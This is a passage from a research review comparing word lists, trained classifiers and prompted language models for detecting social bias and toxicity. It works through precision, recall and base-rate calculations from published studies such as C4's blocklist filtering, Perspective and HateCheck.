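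These are removal rates, though, and nobody read the removed pages to see how many were harmless. The dialect model was trained on tweets linked to census data by location, so it may also misclassify web pages. For example, it might label song lyrics or slang-heavy pornography as African American English regardless of who wrote them. Such errors could inflate the 42%, but they would have to be very common to explain all of the nearly sevenfold gap.

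The filter also affected the models trained on C4. T5's developers built its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, partly from the filtered English text. Because that text never contained "sex" as a word, the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Listed words in ordinary news

Ngo and colleagues looked for words from their blocklist in text that researchers already considered acceptable. They found them in 2.3% of the test examples in the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text that researchers use to test language models. They had already edited the list so that it wouldn't remove mentions of identity, because the original included "asian" and "canadian".

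Ngo and colleagues print two dozen examples. Some are abusive, such as a demand that gay people keep their "disgusting perversion" in the closet, but more than half seem harmless. One discusses whether a Christian can live in a society where abortion is legal, and another reports on the future of nude dancing clubs in Iowa. "Do I look fat in this suicide vest?" is a joke in poor taste, but it isn't about any group. Ngo and colleagues chose the examples, so the proportion of harmless ones may not hold for the 2.3% as a whole.

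They also measured how filtering affects a model. When asked to predict the last word of a passage, a model trained on unfiltered text got 68.0% right, while one trained on text filtered with the blocklist got 62.2%. The loss of harmless text is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this drop. Another model, trained on the blocklist-filtered text after a second filter had removed still more of it, got 67.5%, even though the second filter couldn't restore anything the list had taken out.

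### What the list left in

A word list also misses toxic text that contains none of its words. In C4, which was filtered to remove toxic words, a lexicon of toxic terms matches only 0.01% of documents, but a trained classifier flags 5.75%. The gap is much smaller in OpenWebText, a web collection without this filtering, where the lexicon matches 13.8% of documents and the classifier flags 16.5%.

The lexicon's result for C4 is close to zero because the filter had already deleted most pages containing such words. The count will be low even if the remaining pages contain biased statements about women or Muslims, so a lexicon baseline can't evaluate a filter built from a similar lexicon.

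The 5.75% figure isn't a reliable measure of hateful pages either. The classifier judged each sentence separately and flagged a document if any sentence looked toxic, so one mistake is enough to flag a long page. Still, people can easily write hate speech without using a listed word. Davidson and colleagues quote a tweet saying that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. It contains no slur, and their classifier, which relied heavily on vocabulary, labelled it neither hateful nor offensive.

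### Whether developers still filter this way

Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2021 that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text. Among ten widely used corpora released up to 2023, only C4's makers explicitly filtered for toxic content by matching keywords, so the practice doesn't seem to have become standard in openly documented corpora.

The effects of word-list filtering have outlasted the practice because developers reuse old corpora. About half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, an open collection from 2023, come from C4 and had therefore already passed the word list, although RedPajama also contains plenty of text with listed words. Ngo and colleagues also built their 366-gigabyte dataset partly from C4, so even the text they called unfiltered lacked some of the pages the list had removed.

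For newer corpora, Udagawa and colleagues propose using the word list only to find sentences about a group, rather than deleting every page that contains a listed word. They then delete enough of the negative sentences to bring their share down to 1% for every group. In a trial, the probability of finding "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its original value, while "generosity" became slightly more common in sentences about Arab people. They haven't trained a language model on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

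Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they select training text, so it is less clear whether they still use word lists. A company could have dropped them entirely, or could still use one before a classifier as a first pass that takes little compute, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

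## How do word lists compare with classifiers and language models on labelled text?

Trained models usually beat word lists on human-labelled text, but the gap varies a lot between studies. Some scores for both kinds of method are less impressive than they look, because flagging every text would score about as well.

### Updating a lexicon from 1974

Cryan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes*, compared word lists with trained classifiers. Many lexicons of gender stereotypes are derived from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire in which people rate how well traits such as "assertive" and "gentle" describe them. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, note that the inventory treats masculinity and femininity as two separate dimensions, so one person can score high on both. Lexicons based on the inventory count "assertive" in a text as a masculine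 word, whoever it describes.

*Measuring Perceptions and Mitigating Bias in Text and Voice* (Cryan, 2023) describes how Cryan and colleagues built an updated lexicon from new crowdworker ratings of adjectives and verbs. The crowdworkers rated how easily they associated each word with a typical man and with a typical woman. A word's score is the t-statistic for the difference, which is larger when the two average ratings are further apart relative to how much individual ratings vary. The researchers then compared the lexicon with classifiers trained directly on labelled articles. Some of these articles fit stereotypes about men or women, and others contradicted them.

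The classifiers didn't need a very large training set to be more accurate than even the updated lexicon, so the old list's age wasn't its only problem. The study reports accuracy and AUC, the probability that a method scores a random positive text above a random negative one. Both measures combine false alarms and missed stereotypes, so they don't show which the lexicon produced more often. The task also differs slightly from finding prejudice, because a true story about a gentle nurse may fit a stereotype about women without being prejudiced.

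### Keyword lists against a prompted language model

In *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021) used language models without further training. They gave a model a post, a question defining what to look for and 32 labelled examples, and had it answer yes or no. The largest model, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters. Most of the posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which is also one of the two sources of bipol's training data.

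Prabhumoye and colleagues ran two simple baselines. The first flagged any post that contained at least one term from a public keyword list. They tried three lists, with 403, more than 1,300 and more than 1,600 terms, and report results only for the best list on each task.

The second baseline represents each post by the TF-IDF weights of its words and measures how similar two posts' weights are. For a new post, it finds the 16 most similar posts labelled offensive and the 16 most similar posts labelled inoffensive, then picks the class with the higher average similarity. Unlike a lexicon, it gives no word a bias score of its own. The word "Muslim" pushes a post towards "offensive" only if it makes the post resemble offensive examples more than inoffensive ones. The baseline therefore depends on labelled examples. When the researchers cut the number of examples from about 35,000 to 100, its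 average AUC over four tasks fell from 0.63 to 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The results are AUC and F1 scores, but it is possible to work out precision and recall from them. For a method that answers only yes or no,

AUC = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

The best keyword list had an AUC of 0.583 at finding offensive posts, so its recall was only 17 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate. This gap, the list's F1 score and the base rate of 57.8% are enough to calculate both rates.

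| Method | AUC | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best keyword list | 0.583 | 0.709 | 81% | 64% | 63% |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.636 | 0.728 | 79% | 51% | 68% |
| MT-NLG with 32 examples | 0.786 | 0.822 | 83% | 26% | 82% |
| Flagging every post | 0.500 | 0.733 | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The keyword list found nearly as many of the offensive posts as the language model did, but it flagged far more inoffensive ones, which accounts for almost all of the model's advantage. The list's F1 was 0.709, lower than the score from flagging every post.

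These rates assume that both printed scores come from the same yes-or-no answers. The task of finding intentional insults supports this assumption for the keyword list. The same calculation implies that the list flagged 74% of posts in both tasks, which is expected if the list and the posts were the same. For lewd language, no set of yes-or-no answers could produce both of the list's scores, so those two scores may come from different lists.

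The language model did worse than other methods on some tasks. On lewd language, its F1 was 0.41, while a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on labelled posts) scored 0.81. One task on a second dataset, HASOC, was to separate insults aimed at somebody from untargeted ones. The best keyword list had a macro F1 of 0.41 and MT-NLG had 0.36. Calling every insult targeted would have scored 0.46, so neither was useful for this task.

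### Scores that change with the topic

A word list gives "poorly" the same score wherever it appears. In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) built a model that adjusts a word's score for each article. They studied subjective wording in Wikipedia rather than social bias. Their data was about 896,000 pairs of article versions, from just before and just after an editor corrected a neutrality problem, and the task was to pick the more biased version in each pair.

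The model scores word w in article i as

B(w, i) = (W tᵢ + b) · v(w)

Here v(w) is the word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tᵢ combines the embeddings of all the words in the article. The model learns W and b from the pairs. "Poorly" scores 324 in an article about a baseball player, where it is a judgement of his performance, and 31 in an article about hydrogen storage, where it describes how something burns.

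| Method | Pairs it judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Count of words on Wikipedia's "Words to Watch" list | 63.4% |
| Learned scores, the same in every article | 75.3% |
| Learned scores, adjusted for topic | 76.8% |
| Adjusted scores, with a separate embedding for each use of a word | 77.6% |

One of the researchers got 74% right on a sample of 100 pairs, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

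Without W, the formula gives each word a fixed score, so the third method is in effect a lexicon that covers the whole vocabulary. It did 12 percentage points better than the hand-made list, while adjusting for topic added only 1.5 points. Much of the list's weakness therefore came from the choice of words and from counting them all equally, rather than from ignoring context.

However, this task probably understates the value of context. Both versions of the hydrogen article contain "burning poorly", so a wrong score for "poorly" largely cancels out when a method compares them. The error wouldn't cancel out if the method had to classify a single article as biased or unbiased.

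Adjusting for topic also doesn't distinguish between two uses of a word in the same article. The fourth method would give "terrible" the same score in a quotation as in the writer's own voice. The fifth can in principle tell them apart, because it computes a new embedding for each use. In an article about a metal band, the fifth method correctly picked out "without a doubt", while the fourth missed it and wrongly picked out "amp".

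### Language models on twelve datasets

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined 12 English datasets into a benchmark, which they revised in April 2026. Each of its 46,781 texts is labelled for whether it targets people on any of nine axes, such as race, disability or age. The main results don't include a word list, but they give false positives and false negatives separately. Precision in the table below is calculated from F1 and recall, and these figures also imply that about 74% of the test texts are biased.

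| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 85% | 53% | 82% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 10 examples | 95% | 56% | 83% | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3, no examples | 56% | 18% | 90% | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 95% | 33% | 89% | 0.92 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 95% | 23% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Flagging every text | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0.85 |

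Without examples, the four general language models that Majumdar and colleagues prompted all had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.84, slightly worse than flagging everything. With five or ten examples, the models found 92% to 98% of the biased texts but also flagged 55% to 78% of the unbiased ones. That false positive rate is about as bad as the keyword list's 64% on offensive posts, though the unbiased texts here may be harder because many of them mention a group. The models date from 2024 and weren't asked to reason step by step, so current models may do considerably better.

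The fine-tuned models did better with far less computing. RoBERTa-base typically took 13 milliseconds per text, compared with 591 for Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples. But the fine-tuned models had an advantage because they trained on other texts from the same 12 datasets. Majumdar and colleagues reduced this advantage by removing 3,657 near-duplicates from the test data, but a model can still learn what each dataset looks like. Three of the datasets contain no unbiased texts, so a model that recognised their style could correctly flag every text in them. DeBERTa also had a perfect score on BEC-Pro, a set of formulaic sentences about gender and occupations. I expect all the fine-tuned models to do worse on texts from a new source.

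### Stereotypes in ordinary words

Llama Guard 3 is a guardrail model, which developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It did well on openly hateful text but missed most stereotypes, even with ten examples in the prompt. Three of the datasets contain only biased text, so recall can be calculated from F1 alone. In these, Llama Guard found 68% of the texts in ImplicitHate and 67% of those in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but 34% of the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs. On the datasets about gender and occupations, its F1 was below 0.01.

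A list of slurs has the same gap for a simpler reason: people can state a stereotype without using a hostile word. Doughman and Khreich give the examples "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaign", which assumes that senators are men, and "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company", which assumes that mothers look after the children. They sort gender bias into ten subtypes and recommend a lexicon for only two: job titles and similar terms (such as "chairman") and new coinages (such as "mantini"). For the other eight, including stereotypes, sexism and the use of "he" for people in general, they recommend a trained model. These recommendations are their judgement rather than a test result.

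The test data for *MABPD*, a media-bias system with a graded lexicon, give a rough idea of how much a word list can miss. Experts labelled 2,299 of the 4,121 news sentences biased, but only 1,173 sentences contain a term from the lexicon. Even if all 1,173 were biased, the lexicon's recall would be only 51% (1,173 / 2,299). This limit would be somewhat higher if the count covers only the 449 terms in the released files, because the running system uses 793. The paper doesn't report the lexicon's accuracy on its own.

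The whole system, in which several AI agents debate only the ambiguous sentences, had 85% recall and 87% precision. A single agent had 54% recall and 90% precision, so the extra agents mainly helped the system find more biased sentences.

A term's grade was also weak evidence of whether a sentence containing it was biased. Across 48 terms, the correlation between a term's grade and the share of its sentences that experts had labelled biased was 0.27, which could be due to chance. The researchers report this to show that they hadn't fitted the grades to the test data.

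Some bias does not show in the wording. When the researchers read 100 of the biased sentences that the full system had missed, they attributed 46 to the omission of relevant facts and 32 to the choice of sources. No word list could find these, and a language model would need information about what the writer had left out.

### When a language model checks the flags

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a language model to check a simpler method's flags. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) did this for bias in machine translation. Its rules flag a translation if it differs enough in meaning from a human reference translation and either a listed word appears in only one of the two texts or the translation adds a name of a sensitive type. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed 928 of the 1,902 flags, or 49%.

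The agreement of about 49% with the judge is a measure of precision only if the judge is right. Sayeedi and colleagues also had people label 1,439 translations, and according to those labels the judge was often wrong.

| Group of translations | Number labelled | Biased according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rules, confirmed by the judge | 851 | 299 (35%) |
| Flagged by the rules, rejected by the judge | 294 | 14 (5%) |
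| Flagged by neither | 294 | 0 |

In this sample, the rules had a precision of 27.3% and a recall of 100%, and the judge had a precision of 35.1% and a recall of 95.5%. But the judge had confirmed 74% of the sampled flags, compared with 49% of all flags. If the sampled flags are typical of the confirmed and unconfirmed groups, about 370 of the 1,902 flags were right. The rules' precision would then be about 20%, less than half the share of flags that the judge confirmed.

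The perfect recall is also uncertain because it rests on only 294 unflagged translations. None of them was biased, but the true rate of bias among unflagged translations could still be as high as about 1%. In a collection with 20,000 unflagged translations, a 1% rate would mean 200 missed cases.

The judge was still useful for discarding flags, since people found bias in only 5% of those it rejected, but its approval of a flag was much weaker evidence that bias was present.

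### How the choice of texts changes the result

Methods that learned from labelled text beat hand-made lists on gender stereotypes, offensive posts and Wikipedia's wording. Because the texts and definitions of bias differed so much, this result probably doesn't depend on any one dataset. Sorting targeted from untargeted insults is an exception, but the language model did worse than a trivial rule on that task. Hand-made lists also seem able to reach high recall only by flagging a lot of harmless text, as both the keyword list and the translation rules did.

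The precision and recall figures don't carry over from one collection to another. If researchers collect posts by searching for slurs, as Davidson and colleagues did, a list of those slurs will have a recall of 100% on the sample, because the search excluded every hateful post without one. News sentences that researchers choose by topic contain plenty of bias expressed in ordinary words, and a list of slurs will miss much of it.

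Precision depends even more on the collection. More than half of the posts in Prabhumoye and colleagues' test were offensive. If only 1% had been, the keyword list's precision would have been 1.3% instead of 63%, and the language model's 3.2% instead of 82%.

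## Do trained classifiers and language models react to the same words?

Many older classifiers reacted to the same words as lexicons do. Early toxicity models, for example, gave high scores to harmless sentences because they contained "gay", even though the models used no hand-written word list. Recent language models make far fewer of these mistakes on short test sentences. More of their errors have other causes, such as applying a very broad definition of hate speech or misreading misspelled text.

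### How a classifier learns a word list

During training, a classifier adjusts its weights so that its output matches the labels on its examples as closely as possible. It learns to treat any word that is more common in the examples labeled biased as evidence of bias, whatever the word means.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this pattern in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 10,000 comments would include 960 toxic ones. Fifty of the 10,000 would contain "gay", and about 29 of those would be toxic and 21 non-toxic.

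According to a figure Kurrek and colleagues cite, 58% of Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic. If a classifier scores "I am a gay man", and the other four words are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, its best estimate is a 58% chance that the sentence is toxic. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags the sentence.

This shortcut lowers the training error because flagging all 50 comments produces 21 mistakes, while flagging none produces 29. A model that uses context could do better than either, but it would have to learn the difference from only 21 harmless examples in every 10,000 comments.

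The same calculation gives very different results for other identity terms. The last column is approximate because the published frequencies for rare words are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
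| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

A hand-made list of identity terms would treat all six words alike, but a classifier learns to weight them by how often they appeared in abusive comments. It should therefore make few mistakes on "atheist" and many on "gay".

### Adding harmless examples

If the training data has too few harmless comments with these words, the obvious remedy is to add more. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages containing the worst-affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, as non-toxic examples. By the figures above, balancing "gay" alone would take about 3,200 of them.

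They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", with different identity terms in the same slot. For each term, they measured how far its false-positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, and the classifier remained about as accurate on ordinary comments. When they added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead, the total rose slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not just from having more data.

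Jigsaw, the Google unit where Dixon and colleagues worked, used this remedy in a later version of Perspective, its toxicity-scoring service. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the later version was less likely than the earlier one to give high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but still did so to some extent.

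Two years later, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported that "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective flagged, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. One of the researchers read 50 at random and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. When the language model was trained on toxicity-filtered data, 30.2% of its flagged texts contained "gay". Filtering had probably removed much of the open abuse, so mistakes about identity terms made up more of what Perspective still flagged.

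*SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which BERT, a more capable language model that takes the surrounding words into account, still gave identity terms too much weight and neglected their context.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Andrade, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Detoxify, a set of open-source toxicity models. The version designed to reduce bias scores "You're white" at 0.25 and "You're black" at 0.89, on a scale where 1 is most toxic. VADER, which rates sentiment with a word list, finds nothing negative in either sentence. The word list does better on this pair, presumably because "black" isn't on it. One pair of sentences can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates an advantage of written lists, which is that people can check them for entries that don't belong.

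### When the labels are wrong

Balancing the training data assumes that the labels are right. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that labels are often wrong for African American English. They trained one classifier on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with a word list, and another on a separate set of about 100,000 tweets. They then compared false positives by dialect, which they inferred from each tweet's vocabulary.

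| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets, wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second set, wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels. If the annotators also labeled harmless tweets in this dialect as offensive, some flags counted as correct are wrong too, and the real gap is larger.

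Sap and colleagues asked new groups of workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. Workers given no further information said yes in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% for workers who were asked to think about the author's likely race. All three groups read the same wording, so some workers in the first group were probably reacting to unfamiliar usage or to words such as reclaimed slurs.

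A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the annotators' reactions, and training it on more labels collected the same way would lead to the same mistake. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect find the second sentence harmless.

### Wrong flags from bipol's classifiers

On the COPA test, bipol's DeBERTa classifier flagged 14 of 400 sentences. Alkhaled and colleagues list three of these flags as mistakes:

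- "the woman dangled the biscuit above the dog"
- "the terrorist set off the bomb"
- "the boy got a black eye"

The words "woman" and "black" may have triggered two of them. The training data contains many hostile comments about women, including one that asks who would read a book by a woman. But the classifier didn't flag a sentence about writing a thank-you note to a grandmother, so not every female term triggers it. "Black eye" also describes an injury, and the violent content may have raised the score. Replacing "woman" with "chef", or "black eye" with "bruise", would help separate these explanations, but Alkhaled and colleagues don't report such a test.

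The paper counts a fourth flag, on "the cowgirl threw her lasso towards the horse", as correct because "cowgirl" is a gendered term like "chairman". But the paper defines bias as unfair prejudice, so this flag looks like another false positive.

All 14 flags could be wrong. On its own test data, the DeBERTa classifier flagged 7.1% of the texts labelled unbiased. At that rate, it would flag about 28 of 400 unbiased sentences, twice as many as it flagged in COPA. COPA's plain sentences are probably easier to classify than online comments, so its error rate there may be lower. Still, the flags alone are very weak evidence that COPA contains any bias.

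A bipol classifier flagged "the clerk earns more than the guard because he is lazy and careless", a sentence from WinoBias, the set of sentences about pronouns. It also flagged the version with "she", although neither version makes a claim about a group.

The classifier made the same decision for both pronouns, so the choice between "he" and "she" didn't determine it. The classifier may still respond to gender, though. It may have given the two versions different scores that were both above the cut-off, or it may treat any gendered pronoun as a sign of bias, in which case swapping them would change nothing.

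A pronoun alone can't be enough to trigger a flag, since every WinoBias sentence has one and the three classifiers flagged only 1% to 3% of the 1,584 sentences. The phrase "lazy and careless" is the most likely cause, since the classifiers were trained on ratings of toxicity and offensiveness, not bias. A list of gendered words would also flag both sentences, but because of their pronouns.

### Finding the words a model relies on

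Input-based explanations give each word in a text a score for its contribution to the model's output. One method removes a word and records how much the output changes. Another uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of these methods on hate-speech models, using online comments that contained identity terms but no slurs. They swapped the group in each comment, for example by changing "black" to "white", and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They then checked whether the explanation scores picked out the comments with the largest changes.

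Swapping the racial group changed BERT's output by an average of 3.2 percentage points and that of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, by 2.6. Changes of that size would not alter most decisions, though a small average can include a few large shifts.

False-positive rates for comments about black and white people differed by half a percentage point in BERT and by 7.1 points in Qwen3-4B, the language model. Each group's rate was measured on different comments, so some of the gap may come from the comments' other content.

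The best explanation methods were good at finding the predictions that depended on the group. Wang and colleagues compared one of these methods with two language models that judged whether each of 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B relied on bias or stereotypes.

| Method | Predictions marked as biased | Average change after a swap, marked | Average change after a swap, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 86 | 0.07 points | 2.59 points |
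| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |
| Gradient score, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |

Qwen3-4B did worse than chance at judging whether its own predictions were biased. The ones it marked as biased hardly depended on the group. The larger judge did better but still missed most of the predictions that changed with the group.

The comparison somewhat favours the gradient method because the gradient score and the swap test both measure how the model's output responds to changes in the identity term, so we should expect them to agree. The judges had to infer that response from the outside. The result is good evidence against asking a language model whether another model's decision was biased, but it has less bearing on whether a language model can recognise prejudice in a text.

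The swap test has the same limitation as the WinoBias pair. A model that wrongly flags "I am a black man" and "I am a white man" with equal confidence still gets a perfect score.

Training a model to pass the swap test can make other errors worse. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, the average change for race on the swap test fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. But the gap in false-positive rates between comments about black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in missed hate speech grew from 10 to 18 points. None of the remedies they tested improved every measure.

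### Recent systems on harmless and quoted text

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flagged too many replies to hate speech and too many reclaimed slurs. All five also missed hateful text that used coded language, as one would expect of systems that depend heavily on vocabulary. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

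Models that handle images can make the same mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of hateful memes, describes a neutral meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful. It attributes both errors to the word "Jewish" in the caption. This is plausible, since both models gave religion or ethnicity as their reason, but confirming it would require testing the meme without that word.

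The best evidence on newer models comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences, many of which are identical except for which of seven groups they name.

On harmless sentences that were identical for all seven groups, GLM wrongly flagged those about Black people more often, by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8). The gap was larger across all harmless sentences, where it wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

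A list of identity terms would flag every one of those identical sentences because each names a group, so GLM avoids at least nine in ten of the list's false positives on this kind of text. The advantage is probably smaller on real posts, because HateCheck's sentences are short and clear. The models may also have seen them in training, as HateCheck has been public since 2021. On the more varied texts that Majumdar and colleagues collected, prompted models from 2024 flagged more than half of the unbiased texts.

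Quoted prejudice is still harder for MiniMax, which flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate speech to challenge it. A list containing the quoted words would flag them all. MiniMax's explanations often identified the text as a quotation but still cited the repeated phrase as the problem. A model's explanations don't always match how it reached its answer, but if these do, MiniMax recognized the quotations and applied a stricter rule than the test does. Clearer instructions might fix that.

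Even simple classifiers can learn to separate abuse from condemnation if their training data contains both. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests this in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with 144 sentences that either use a misogynistic slur or condemn its use. The researchers replaced each slur with the same placeholder, so a classifier had to rely on the other words, such as "galat" ("wrong"). The best classifier flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. It had in effect learned a list of words that signal disapproval, which works well on sentences written for the test but might easily fail on other text.

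### Errors that a word list doesn't make

Some of the mistakes Wang and Song found have little to do with vocabulary. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse that wasn't aimed at a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". The models labelled them hate speech, but HateCheck's definition requires an attack on a protected group. A list of identity terms would correctly pass that example because it names no group. Many readers would also call it hateful in the everyday sense, so these errors mostly come from a difference in definitions.

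Identity terms can also make a model less likely to flag a sentence. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hate speech but labeled the same sentence about women personal dislike. Among hateful sentences that differed only in the group named, Hy4 missed those about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition that explicitly covers sex narrowed both gaps slightly, but the changes could be due to chance. A word list that includes all seven groups can't produce this kind of gap.

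Misspelled text causes a further problem for language models that act as judges. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces FABLE, a test with 3,822 items. In one item, two named employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge decides whether a language model's answer supports the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues count "neither" as a neutral judgment and either name as a biased one.

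They then added typos to about three in ten of the longer words in each answer and asked the judges again.

| Judge | Changed from neutral to biased | Changed from biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama, the oldest of the four, changed about 11% of its neutral judgments to biased but almost none of its biased judgments to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed fewer than 2% in either direction, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Informal spelling, such as "u" for "you", had similar effects. The problem therefore seems to shrink as models improve, and it may matter little for the strongest current ones.

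The study measures whether judgments are stable, not whether they are correct. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the newly chosen person was the one a stereotype would target. In one of their examples, the answer names only one of the two people and says there is no information about her stamina. A judge that picks her after the typos are added may just be matching the only name it can still recognize. That would resemble a lexicon's error, since the judge would be reacting to a name and missing the rest of the sentence, but it isn't evidence that the judge detects prejudice.

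Unusual spelling also raises the scores of some toxicity classifiers. Andrade and colleagues report that Detoxify's standard model scores "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76, although neither version contains an insult or mentions a group. For people who regularly write in a dialect or informal spelling, this adds to the false positives that Sap and colleagues found.

Typos have the opposite effect on a word list. "Womna" doesn't match "woman", so a list that requires exact matches would flag fewer posts as the spelling got worse. On a badly typed forum, a fragile judge could overestimate the share of biased posts while a list of slurs missed some of the abuse.

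## How should a bias classifier be tested, given these errors?

Alkhaled and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier has a recall of 60%, a false-positive rate of 7.3% and a precision of 80% on its own test set, where 33% of the texts are labeled "biased". Its precision will probably be much lower on other text, because most collections contain far less bias than the test set. A useful test therefore has to cover the kind of text the classifier will be used on and show which sentences cause the errors.

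### Precision at other base rates

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N texts, πN are biased and the classifier flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are unbiased and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At a base rate of 3%, precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.070), or 20%. Four out of five flags would be wrong, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

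| Base rate | Share of texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 24.6% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 48% |
| 3% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 0.7% | 7.6% | 6% |
| 0% | 7.3% | 0% |

At the bottom of the table, the share of texts flagged differs by only 1.6 percentage points between a collection in which 3% of texts are biased and one with no bias. The raw share is therefore nearly useless for telling the two apart.

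When bias is rare, reducing false positives improves precision more than finding more of the biased texts does. At a base rate of 3%, perfect recall would raise precision from 20% to 30%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 34%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles the same problem. If one view in 1,000 is of content that breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its LLM prompts to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

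### Correcting the share of flagged texts

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the share of flagged texts, q, to the base rate. The share is

q = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. On RoBERTa's own test set it gives (0.246 − 0.073) / (0.600 − 0.073), or 33%. This necessarily matches the share of texts labelled biased, because the rates come from the same texts.

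With RoBERTa's error rates, the raw share of texts flagged as biased is too high when fewer than about 15% of the texts are biased and too low when more are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding threshold for language-model judges, which have the same problem, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

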